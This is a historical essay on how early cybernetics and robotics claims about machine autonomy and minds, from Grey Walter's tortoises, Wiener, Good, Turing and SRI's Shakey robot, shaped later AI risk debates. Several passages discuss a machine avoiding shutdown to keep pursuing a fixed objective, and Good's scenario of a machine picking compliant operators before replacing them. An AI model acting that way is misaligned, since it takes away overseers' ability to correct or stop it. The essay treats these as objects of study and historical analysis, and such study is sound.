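# How early robotics researchers' claims about machine autonomy and robot minds shaped later AI risk debates

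## What the early robots were and what "autonomy" and "mind" meant

In the decades after the Second World War, researchers in Britain and the United States began to build machines that could steer themselves, solve puzzles and handle objects. The work fell into three overlapping fields: cybernetics, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. Some of these researchers told newspapers, funders and general readers that machines would soon act on their own, think, and perhaps replace their makers. Similar statements are now common in the literature on AI risk. AI risk means possible serious harm from AI systems, including human extinction, loss of control and less extreme harms.

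### Three fields and the people who paid for them

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a target state, acts to shrink the gap, and measures again. A thermostat does this with temperature, and a person does it when reaching for a cup. Cyberneticians therefore hoped that one theory would cover both nerves and circuits, and building small robots was one way to test it.

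The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Rehak (2025) notes in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that they used the term partly to solicit research funds. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls AI "an intellectual brand invented to win funding". Most AI researchers wrote programs for digital computers that could play chess, prove theorems or process sentences. By the 1960s the work centred on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

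AI research was never sharply separated from cybernetics. Nilsson (1984), in *The SRI Artificial Intelligence Center*, traces one of the main AI groups, at the Californian contract laboratory SRI, to its founder Charles Rosen's interest, around 1960, in "learning machines" and "self-organizing systems", both cybernetic themes. The group later built Shakey, a wheeled robot controlled by a planning program.

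Industrial robots have a separate origin. In 1954 the inventor George Devol filed a patent for a programmable arm, which he called a Programmed Article Transfer Device. Two years later he described it at a party to Joseph Engelberger, an engineer who loved Isaac Asimov's science fiction. "Sounds like a robot to me," Engelberger said, according to the trade association that Smithsonian Magazine cites. The resulting machine, the Unimate, weighed 4,000 pounds and started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey. It was called a robot, but it moved hot castings by following a stored sequence of motions and had very little of what the laboratories meant by autonomy.

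Bharadva reports in *Joseph F Engelberger* that Engelberger got private money for the Unimate by persuading the chief executive of his parent company, Condec, to finance it. American AI research relied on defence money. The National Research Council's history *Funding a Revolution* (1999) attributes most federal support for AI to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at first ARPA) and other military units, with smaller programmes at the health, science and space agencies. For the first ten to fifteen years, the leading laboratories could spend this money with little pressure to deliver applications.

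Researchers therefore often made forecasts in front of people who controlled funding. Around the time the Defense Department set up ARPA in 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, addressed the Operations Research Society of America, which had close military ties. According to Technology's Stories (2018), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. A forecast made in such a setting could be both a scientific opinion and a sales pitch, though the setting does not show that Simon and Newell were insincere.

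### Two meanings of autonomy

Operational autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. For example, a hospital robot taking a tray to room 12 can use its map and sensors to choose the shortest route, detect a closed fire door and compute a way round it. A porter could do the same, but could also put the tray down and go home, or decide to leave hospital work and train as a cook. Philosophers call that ability to choose one's own ends personal autonomy.

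The distinction is standard, though the labels vary. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "weak" autonomy for choosing the means to goals that somebody else has set, and "strong" autonomy for setting the goals. Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, applies the distinction to the self-driving car. The car's purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, is set in advance, and "autonomous" refers only to whether it can carry out that general instruction in the situations it meets.

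The word "autonomy" covers both because two professions adopted it separately. Its Greek roots mean "self" and "law", and it originally described city-states that governed themselves. Immanuel Kant applied it to the will. For him, a person acts autonomously when she follows a moral law that she gives herself, rather than one that comes from a ruler, a priest or her own appetites. Later philosophers dropped the moral requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes the account that Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed in the 1970s, in which a person is autonomous in an action if she has a desire to do it and a second-order desire that endorses the first.

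Engineers' use of "autonomous" started from the factory. Rehak explains that designers of a conveyor belt or an assembly line fix both the goal and every step towards it, and that engineers called a technical system "autonomous" when it had more flexibility about the steps, although designers still set the goal. Newspaper coverage of driverless cars and drones then brought this specialist usage to readers who knew the word's other meaning.

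Critics of Frankfurt point out that a hypnotist might implant a second-order desire as easily as a first-order one. John Christman answered by making the history of a desire part of the test for autonomy. The same problem arises with machines. An engineer could write a program that ranks its own goals and endorses some of them, but every ranking would still originate with the engineer or the training data. That does not settle whether a machine could meet the philosophers' standard, because children also get their values from outside themselves.

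The line between autonomy and automaticity is also blurry from a technical standpoint. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the complaint of philosophers such as Julian Nida-Rümelin that engineers confuse the two, but concedes that learning algorithms run more independently than a coffee machine and that the boundary is fluid. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, put tools on a six-step scale that starts with the hand axe. Their fifth step is a social robot that registers how often its owner forgets the door key and starts memory games without being told to, setting a small aim of its own under human supervision. They leave the sixth step, total autonomy, to science fiction.

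Funk and Coeckelbergh worry about an error of inference. "Autonomous" describes how a robot operates, but when we call a person autonomous, we also mean that we should respect her choices and hold her responsible for them. Anyone who applies this second meaning to a robot without argument is giving it rights or blame merely because of a word. Some evidence suggests that people do this. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* reviews earlier experiments, including one in which Lima and colleagues found that describing AIs and robots as "fully autonomous" raised support for granting them rights. The same 2024 paper also cites Złotowski and colleagues, whose participants felt more negative about autonomous robots than about non-autonomous ones because they saw a threat to jobs and to human uniqueness.

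The distinction between operational and personal autonomy matters to the AI risk debate. According to Totschnig, the predominant view among writers on long-term risk, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a rational machine would never change its final goal, since changing the goal would work against achieving it. On that view, the danger comes from a machine with great operational autonomy and a badly chosen goal, but no personal autonomy. Totschnig thinks instead that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well revise its goal, and he questions how confident anyone could be that the new one would include respect for human beings. Neither position depends on the robots of 1950 or 1970 having made choices of their own.

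### Literal and descriptive claims about minds

Robot mind claims, statements that a machine thinks, believes, feels or is aware, are ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose an engineer says that the hospital robot "believes" the fire door is open. If she means that the robot's map lists the door as open and that the robot will therefore drive that way, her claim is descriptive. Anyone can check it by reading the map, and she could have said "stores" instead of "believes". The claim is literal if she means that the robot holds a belief as the porter does, and reading the map will not settle whether that is true.

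Simon and Newell were speaking literally when they declared, in the talk with the chess forecast, that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", as quoted in Technology's Stories. Both men held that thinking is the processing of symbols. If so, the statement is less wild than it sounds, but an audience without that theory would have heard a much larger claim. Alan Turing had been more careful. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he took up the question "Can machines think?", remarked that settling it by the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking a Gallup poll, and replaced it with a question about performance in an imitation game.

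Some claims about machine minds came from users. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's words into ready-made questions or falling back on phrases like "Please go on." He wanted to show how easy it is to simulate understanding. Users inside and outside the profession still credited the program with empathy and a personality, and Rehak relates that this turned Weizenbaum into one of the fiercest critics of such claims.

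Researchers still use mental terms both descriptively and literally. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses an agent's "intention" descriptively, specifying that for practical purposes the word means only an impetus for action. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses mental terms literally when it says that AI agents are not known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally discussed them. Early roboticists seldom added such clarifications, and the journalists who reported their words to the public had no reason to add them.

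### What people expected before any robot worked

When the early robots appeared, the public already had a story about machines overtaking people. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler had just read Darwin and applied his theory of evolution to steam engines and watches. He wrote that we "are ourselves creating our own successors" by giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would serve them as intellect had served humanity. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Their lives might be comfortable, since the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and building new machines. But he called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already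 begun.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant his letter, and he kept changing his mind. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces his views from the letter to an 1865 piece that treats machines as extensions of the human body, and then to the novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which machines live as parasites on the people who improve them.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. His robots are factory workers made of artificial living matter and built without feelings. A scientist at the factory gives some of them pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and rise up. The humans have only the secret formula for making more robots left to bargain with. Taylor and Dorin find that, of the early authors they review, only Čapek engaged seriously with human control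 over the machines' reproduction. Most of the others treated the rise of intelligent machines as inevitable, and some welcomed it. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), the last two humans take comfort that their machines will carry on.

Isaac Asimov wanted better-behaved robots, and his story "Runaround" (March 1942) states the Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The manufacturer installs the laws as ranked goals, so Asimov's robots have operational autonomy within fixed limits. The plots are often about the ranking going wrong. In "Runaround", a weakly worded order and a strong drive for self-preservation cancel out, and the robot runs in circles.

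### The later disputes, and how to tell influence from resemblance

The roboticists' claims bear on five later disputes. One is about loss of control. Wiener warned that a machine may carry out the purpose its makers gave it when that is not what they wanted, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1959 that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion" of improvement. A second is about timelines, or when AI will match people, which the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to estimate by comparing computers with the brain. Moravec is also central to a third dispute, about succession, the replacement of humans by intelligent machines as the leading form of intelligence. Some writers fear succession and others look forward to it.

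The dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention after someone activates them, takes its vocabulary directly from the engineers. Suchman and Weber (2016), in *Human–machine autonomies*, quote a US Defense Department roadmap that describes an advance from automatic systems under human control to autonomous ones that make decisions without human interaction. They object to the word "advance" and trace the idea of autonomy through early cybernetics and later robotics. The fifth dispute is about the moral and legal status of machines. A 2016 European Union working definition, which Funk and Coeckelbergh reproduce, counts a robot as "smart" and "autonomous" if, among other things, it acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, a sense of autonomy very different from Kant's.

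Two people can reach the same idea separately, so a similarity between these disputes and the ideas of Butler or the early roboticists does not prove influence. Influence is documented only when a later writer cites the earlier claim, reuses its calculation, or took part in both debates.

Turing passes this test as a reader of Butler, because he said in a 1951 radio talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and that the idea appears in *Erewhon*. Around 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall described a machine with sensors, moving parts and a brain of wheels and bands that would learn from the results of its actions. It sounds much like a cybernetic robot, but Marshall fails the test as an ancestor of cybernetics because he presented the paper to a small Cambridge discussion club and, Taylor and Dorin report, nobody published it until 1994.

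Some citations are stronger evidence of influence than others. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Butler, Čapek, Turing, Good and Moravec, so at least one later writer on AI risk knew these texts. But in the discussion below the timeline, Muehlhauser remarked that the search had not turned up a single good idea he hadn't already met elsewhere. He was looking for forerunners of views he already held. A citation of that sort is weaker evidence that the old claim shaped the new one than a borrowed calculation, or a person who took part in both the earlier and later debates.

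## Grey Walter's tortoises and Norbert Wiener's warning, 1948 to 1965

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built the best-known robots of early cybernetics at a brain research institute in Bristol in 1948 and 1949. They were two small wheeled machines, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. According to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, he thought the secret of the brain lay in its wiring, and he hoped to show that even a few connected cells could produce complicated behaviour. He therefore used as few parts as he could.

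### How the tortoises worked

Joost Rekveld's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* reproduces a text in which Walter lists the tortoise's two receptors, two nerve cells and two effectors. One receptor was a photoelectric cell, and the other was an electrical contact that closed when the shell bumped into something. Walter used vacuum tubes as the nerve cells. They amplified a weak current until it could work a relay, a switch that opens or closes with the current. The effectors were two motors, one that drove the single front wheel and one that turned the steering column holding it. The photocell sat on the same column, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing.

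David Buckley, who has documented the circuit, explains that in the dark the relays ran the driving motor at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, and switched on a small headlight. The front wheel crept forward while turning through a full circle, so the tortoise wandered and its photocell swept the room. When moderate light reached the cell, the steering motor stopped with the wheel pointing at the light, and the tortoise drove towards it.

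When the tortoise got close to a lamp, the light became strong enough to restart the steering motor, and the tortoise veered away. CSULB's *W. Grey Walter and his Turtle Robots* explains that in a collision, the contact under the shell sent the amplifiers into oscillation, which changed the robot's direction. The tortoise then pushed and turned in fits and starts until it was clear of the obstacle.

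Walter also built a hutch with a lamp and a battery charger inside. A tortoise with a full battery approached the lamp, then turned away from the glare. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers lost sensitivity and the lamp no longer triggered the turn. The tortoise then drove in to recharge, although it had no rule for returning to the hutch.

Walter and others described the tortoises' behavior in grander terms. Long-exposure photographs displayed by the University of the West of England record the tortoises' paths as trails of light. In one, Elsie starts to circle a lamp, then moves off to a second lamp when its light reaches the photocell. Walter claimed that this showed an ability to choose between alternatives, but the circuit had no step that compared the two lamps. The steering locked on to whichever light was strong enough when the photocell faced it. A newsreel commentator of the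 time, quoted in a paper by Owen Holland hosted by Texas A&M University, told cinema audiences that Elsie "sees" and responds "in a completely life-like manner". A more restrained caption from the roboticist Hans Moravec, on Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, likens the tortoises' simple reactions to the "intelligence" of bacteria, with the quotation marks in the original.

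### The dance before the mirror

When one of Walter's tortoises faced a mirror, it flickered and jigged about. In *The Living Brain* (1953), he compared it to a clumsy Narcissus. His boldest suggestion was that if people saw an animal behave this way, they might accept it as evidence of some degree of self-awareness.

The tortoises danced in front of mirrors because of their headlights. Walter had first fitted the headlight as a pilot light to show what the steering mechanism was doing, so it was lit only while the steering motor turned. When a tortoise scanned in front of a mirror, its photocell swung round to the mirror and received the reflected beam. The steering motor stopped, as it did for any moderate light, and the headlight went out. With no light in the mirror, the motor started again, the headlight came back on, and the cycle repeated.

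A second tortoise would not produce the same effect, because its headlight depends on its own steering motor. An observer could therefore tell from a tortoise's movements whether it was facing its reflection or another machine, which partly supports Walter's remark. But this difference depends entirely on how the headlight is wired. If the headlight stayed on all the time, the tortoise should approach its reflection as it approaches any other light.

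Later reconstruction supports this reading of the circuit. David Buckley records that Walter's own tortoise, one of a batch built for the 1951 Festival of Britain, was found in 1995 and that two replicas followed, at least one with valves from the period. The original is now in the Science Museum in London. These machines have slightly different valves from Elsie but share its basic design, which had no way to store a picture of the tortoise or match one to incoming light.

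Walter's suggestion was conditional. It could mean either that the tortoise had a little self-awareness or that jigging in front of a mirror is poor evidence of self-awareness in anything. The tortoise's circuit makes the second reading more likely. Animal psychologists later required stronger evidence. In the test that Gordon Gallup published in 1970, a chimpanzee had to use a mirror to find a mark on its own face, and none of Walter's tortoises could have done anything comparable.

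### Wiener's argument of 1960

Norbert Wiener worried that machines could be dangerous even if they were not aware of anything. In 1949 he drafted an essay for The New York Times, which never printed it. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that Wiener was already using stories of genies in bottles, and that he predicted machines would do what we ask and not "what we ought to ask them to do". Ten years later he developed this into a full argument, first in a lecture in Chicago and then in the journal Science. The Science article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), begins with the popular reassurance that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People concluded that humans could always correct a machine, so they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take over.

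Wiener thought the reassurance was false, and his evidence was IBM's checkers program. A simple game-playing program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces gained or their mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. Between games, a learning program also reviews the record of earlier ones, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly beat their programmers. The programmer had chosen the features but not the final weights, and could not foresee the play that resulted.

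Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but argued that a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, by which time criticism is useless. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs. An off switch likewise helps only if the operator has enough information, early enough, to know when to press it.

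The machine's goal therefore matters. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. He also considered a learning machine in charge of the button in a nuclear war. Its makers could not train it on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. They would have to use war games instead, and if the scoring left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

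Wiener's main illustration was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The talisman has granted exactly what the father asked for. He also wanted his son to stay alive, but he did not say so, because every listener he had ever dealt with would have taken that for granted. He cannot undo the first wish, so he wishes for his son to come back. This fails in the same way, because "come back" does not specify "alive and well". A ghost knocks at the door, and he has to use the third wish to send it away.

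Wiener concluded from this, in a sentence that later writers quote, that if we use a machine we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly chosen target becomes a disaster when the machine's action is too fast or too irreversible to correct. An owner who reads his stock reports every evening can survive a bad target, since he will notice the pile of bottles and change it. Wiener thought the danger could arise without machines cleverer than people, and he expected the brain to keep its lead at some level for a long time.

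Wiener also made a different, weaker argument in the article. He compared machines to slaves and argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, using the example of a clever Greek slave who dominated a less intelligent Roman master. But the slave had wishes of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a more capable machine would acquire any.

### Samuel's refutation

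Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in Science that September under Wiener's title, with "A Refutation" added. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the key passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer has supplied. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed believed either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

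Samuel's argument is a good answer to Wiener's passage about slaves, because getting better at checkers does not by itself make a program want freedom. In the terms used earlier, Samuel was denying that machines have personal autonomy, and nothing about the machines of 1960 suggests that he was wrong.

On originality, Samuel and Wiener were arguing about different things. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that the program, the data and the rules together determine every output. Samuel was right about that, and Wiener had no need to dispute it. It can also mean that the programmer knows the output in advance, which Samuel's own program disproves. He could not have listed its weights beforehand, or he would presumably have played as well as it did. He could only have traced each weight afterward through the games that produced it.

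Samuel's reply does not address Wiener's concern about wishes granted literally. Wiener feared a machine that carries out only the intentions its programmer "specified in advance", as happened with the father's wish for £200. Samuel's subsidiary intentions make the problem worse, because someone who approves of a goal may not have examined every intermediate step that a machine might derive from it. The reply also leaves Wiener's argument about speed unanswered, since a machine without a will can still finish before its operator reacts.

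Two decades later, Samuel had not changed his mind. In comments he wrote for the mathematician P. R. Masani on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later view of automation as "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified. But in the earlier paper, from the early 1950s, Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, and in one draft Samuel called that conclusion still valid. Wiener had not abandoned it either. In a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he was asked whether computers might get the upper hand, and he answered that the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men traced the danger to human error, but they disagreed about how much harm such errors could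 do once a fast machine was acting on them.

### Turing, Good and the intelligence explosion

Alan Turing had reached the idea of machines taking control before Wiener's article, by a different route. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) reasoned that once machine thinking had started, it would soon outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and placing it, if it came at all, within the next millennium. He did not say what goals the machines would have, so his argument had no equivalent of Wiener's monkey's paw.

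I. J. Good supplied a mechanism for the rapid overtaking. He had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war (as had Donald Michie, later a leader of British AI research), and Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, relates that Turing and Good talked there about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. Good wrote about a coming "explosion" in 1959 and developed the idea in talks in 1962 and 1963. The finished version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Its central argument takes only a few lines:

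1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step seems plausible but also has a gap. Human designers built the first such machine, so a better designer than any human should be able to improve on it. But Good's definition compares the machine with one person, however clever, while large teams with laboratories and factories build computers. A machine that outperformed every individual engineer might still be less capable than the whole industry.

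The fourth step needs much more support than Good gave it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of design ability, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total grows without limit. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) when *r* is less than 1 and grows without limit when *r* is 1 or more. Whether there is an explosion depends on *r* and on how long each round takes, and Good's definition doesn't specify either.

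Good also had to explain how anyone would build the first ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine were possible at all, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. This was a guess. So was his forecast, included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century, which proved wrong. His expectation that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has proved far more accurate, since today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

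Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is hard to meet, because a machine that honestly explains how to control it, and lets people act on the explanation, is already under control in the way that matters most. People would have to achieve that control before the machine could give any advice. In the 1959 version of the argument, which Muehlhauser quotes, Good had said that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was warning that people could not rely on switching off the power, because the machine might recommend its own operators, choosing older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

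Barrat complains that people who quote Good often leave out the docility condition, and the quotation in the organism.earth collection stops just before it. They also tend to omit the paper's first sentence, in which Good declares that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that during the Cold War and hoped such machines would solve problems people could not. In a 1998 biographical note, written in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

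### Borrowed or rediscovered

Good's term, "intelligence explosion," and his argument for it passed directly into the literature on AI risk. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline gives him several entries and lists later treatments of the idea by Eliezer Yudkowsky and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Similar ideas also appeared with no citation of Good. In 1970, for example, Life magazine attributed a prediction of runaway self-improvement to Marvin Minsky.

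The same timeline, by contrast, has no entry for Wiener. Muehlhauser cites Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) for the idea that a machine might follow its instructions to a terrible result. In the story, robots ordered to guard people from harm lobotomise those who resist. Muehlhauser calls the timeline incomplete, but Wiener's article belonged alongside Williamson's story. Its omission is good evidence that the circle around Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom worked out the problem for themselves, with help from fiction. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), on AI in education, similarly judges that AI practitioners had largely disregarded Wiener's warning until machine learning moved out of the laboratory.

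Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, did the most to revive interest in Wiener's warning. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he quotes the sentence about purpose and uses it to state what researchers now call the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Russell identifies Wiener's "purpose put into the machine" with the fixed objective that AI researchers normally give a system to optimise. He proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has to keep learning from what they do. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from reaching the objective. An uncertain machine can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has misjudged what the person wants. Russell's proposal therefore addresses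 Wiener's condition about interference as well as his warning about purpose.

Russell's use of Wiener is documented, but it does not prove that he first learned of the problem from him. Russell also explains it through the myth of King Midas, from which anyone can draw the same lesson. Crediting Wiener has still become standard. In *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Andrew Critch and Russell name Butler and Čapek as the first to recognise the danger in fiction, and say that warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good followed. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey, credits Wiener with starting the concern.

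Later writers have not always kept the whole argument. When *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes Wiener's famous sentence, an ellipsis replaces the clause about action too fast and irrevocable to stop. The shortened quotation keeps the warning about choosing the right values but loses much of the point about the time people have to correct a wrong choice. The chapter also has "interfere effectively" where *Science* printed "efficiently interfere", which suggests that the wording came from a later copy.

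*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, introduces the alignment problem with Wiener's observation and cites Samuel's refutation in a footnote. It connects alignment to a problem that economists and lawyers have long studied, how to make an agent act in the interest of the person who appointed him. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a mathematical paper, cites both Wiener's article and a 1951 broadcast by Turing. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) discusses Wiener's earlier books, from 1948 and 1950, and notes that he was warning about AI before the field had its name.

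Other recent authors take up either Wiener's science or his warning, but not both. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) praises Wiener as a scientist and argues that the past decade's progress is closer to his cybernetics programme of the 1940s than to the Dartmouth plan for AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the warning in its modern form, in which a superintelligent machine, told by its makers to produce as many paperclips as possible, turns everything into paperclips, and people are too slow to understand its strategy or stop it. The paper cites Russell for the alignment problem.

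## Shakey and the 1970 Life magazine article

Wiener and Good addressed their warnings mainly to other scientists. On 20 November 1970, Life magazine brought similar warnings to the general public in a story by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, SRI's wheeled robot. The article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, presented the robot as a machine with a mind of its own. It also quoted AI researchers who expected machines to overtake people before long and feared that people might lose control of them.

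Readers can check most of what Darrach wrote about the robot against SRI's technical reports. His account of what researchers expected is harder to check because it rests on interviews, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, whom he quoted most, disputed the most famous quotation.

### How Shakey moved a box

Shakey was a rack of electronics on a wheeled platform three feet long and two feet wide. It had a television camera and a rangefinder on top, and whisker-like switches around the edge that closed on contact. It had no arms, so it moved things by pushing them. A computer in another room controlled it by radio. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) reprints SRI's reports on the project and distinguishes two complete systems. SRI finished the first in 1969 and the second in 1971. The second used much the same vehicle, with a larger computer and almost entirely new software.

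According to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*, Charles Rosen, who led the group, recalled that they spent a month looking for a good name for the robot before one of them pointed out that it shook "like hell". On its original rubber wheels, the robot rocked for a couple of seconds after moving, and the camera could not take a usable picture until the rocking stopped.

SRI kept Shakey's surroundings simple. The robot worked in a few rooms with flat floors, light walls, dark baseboards and even lighting that left almost no shadows. The objects were plain red, grey or white boxes and wedges.

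One task SRI wrote up for the second system was to block a doorway with a box. Doors connect room A to room B, B to both C and D, and C to D. Shakey starts in A, and box 2 is in C. The operator types an instruction in English telling Shakey to block the doorway between C and D with box 2.

Shakey's programs kept a model of the world as a list of statements in predicate calculus, a formal language of logic. The statements recorded, for instance, that box 2 was in room C, that a certain door joined rooms B and C, and that the robot was at certain coordinates. A translation program turned the typed sentence into a goal in the same language, that box 2 blocks the doorway, and a planning program had to find actions that would make it true.

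The planner was STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. For each action the robot could perform, programmers gave STRIPS a rule with three parts: the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements the action makes false, and those it makes true. For example, the robot can block a doorway only if the robot and a pushable box are in a room next to the doorway and the doorway is clear. Afterwards, STRIPS deletes the old positions of the robot and the box and the statement that the doorway is clear, and adds the statement that the box blocks the doorway.

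With rules in this form, STRIPS can work backwards. The goal is a blocked doorway, so the last action should be to block it. The robot must be in C to do that, so STRIPS looks for an action that puts the robot in C, and continues until it reaches conditions that already hold. The result is a plan with five steps:

1. Go to the door between A and B.
2. Go through it into B.
3. Go to the door between B and C.
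4. Go through it into C.
5. Push box 2 in front of the door between C and D.

The list of deletions in each rule dealt with a problem in the first system. *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972) gives the example of an open window. If the robot drives across the room, a person assumes the window is still open. The first system's theorem-proving program could not conclude this without an axiom stating that driving does not close windows, and it needed similar axioms for other actions and properties. STRIPS keeps a statement unless the rule for an action deletes it.

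Steps 1 and 3 each require a route round any obstacles. The SRI team invented the A* search method to find one. *A Mobile Automaton* (Nilsson, 1969) describes how the first system used it. The program marked points near the corners of obstacles, since the shortest way round a box passes close to its corners, and then searched the network of points. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) reports that variants of A* now plan routes in map software, video games and for the Mars rover Curiosity.

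A* gives each point *n* a score, *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g* is the length of the best route found so far to the point and *h* is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The search always continues from the point with the lowest score. Suppose one corner is 6 feet from the start and 10 feet from the goal in a straight line, while another is 8 feet from the start and 5 feet from the goal. Their scores are 16 and 13, so A* tries the second corner first. If an obstacle raises the score of every route beyond that corner above 16, A* returns to the first. The straight-line estimate never exceeds the actual distance left, so the first complete route that A* selects is the shortest.

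Before Shakey drives into room B, the control program takes a picture through the doorway, because its model has no record of what is inside. In the first system, the camera image became a grid of 120 by 120 points with 16 levels of brightness. A program found the places where brightness changed sharply, fitted short line segments to them, joined these into longer lines, and followed the lowest lines to find where the clear floor ended. It could then calculate distances from the camera's height and angle. If the foot of a wall appears 20 degrees below the horizontal to a camera 4.1 feet above the floor, the wall is 4.1/tan 20°, or about 11 feet, away. The second system relied on vision programs that each did one job, such as checking whether the path ahead was clear.

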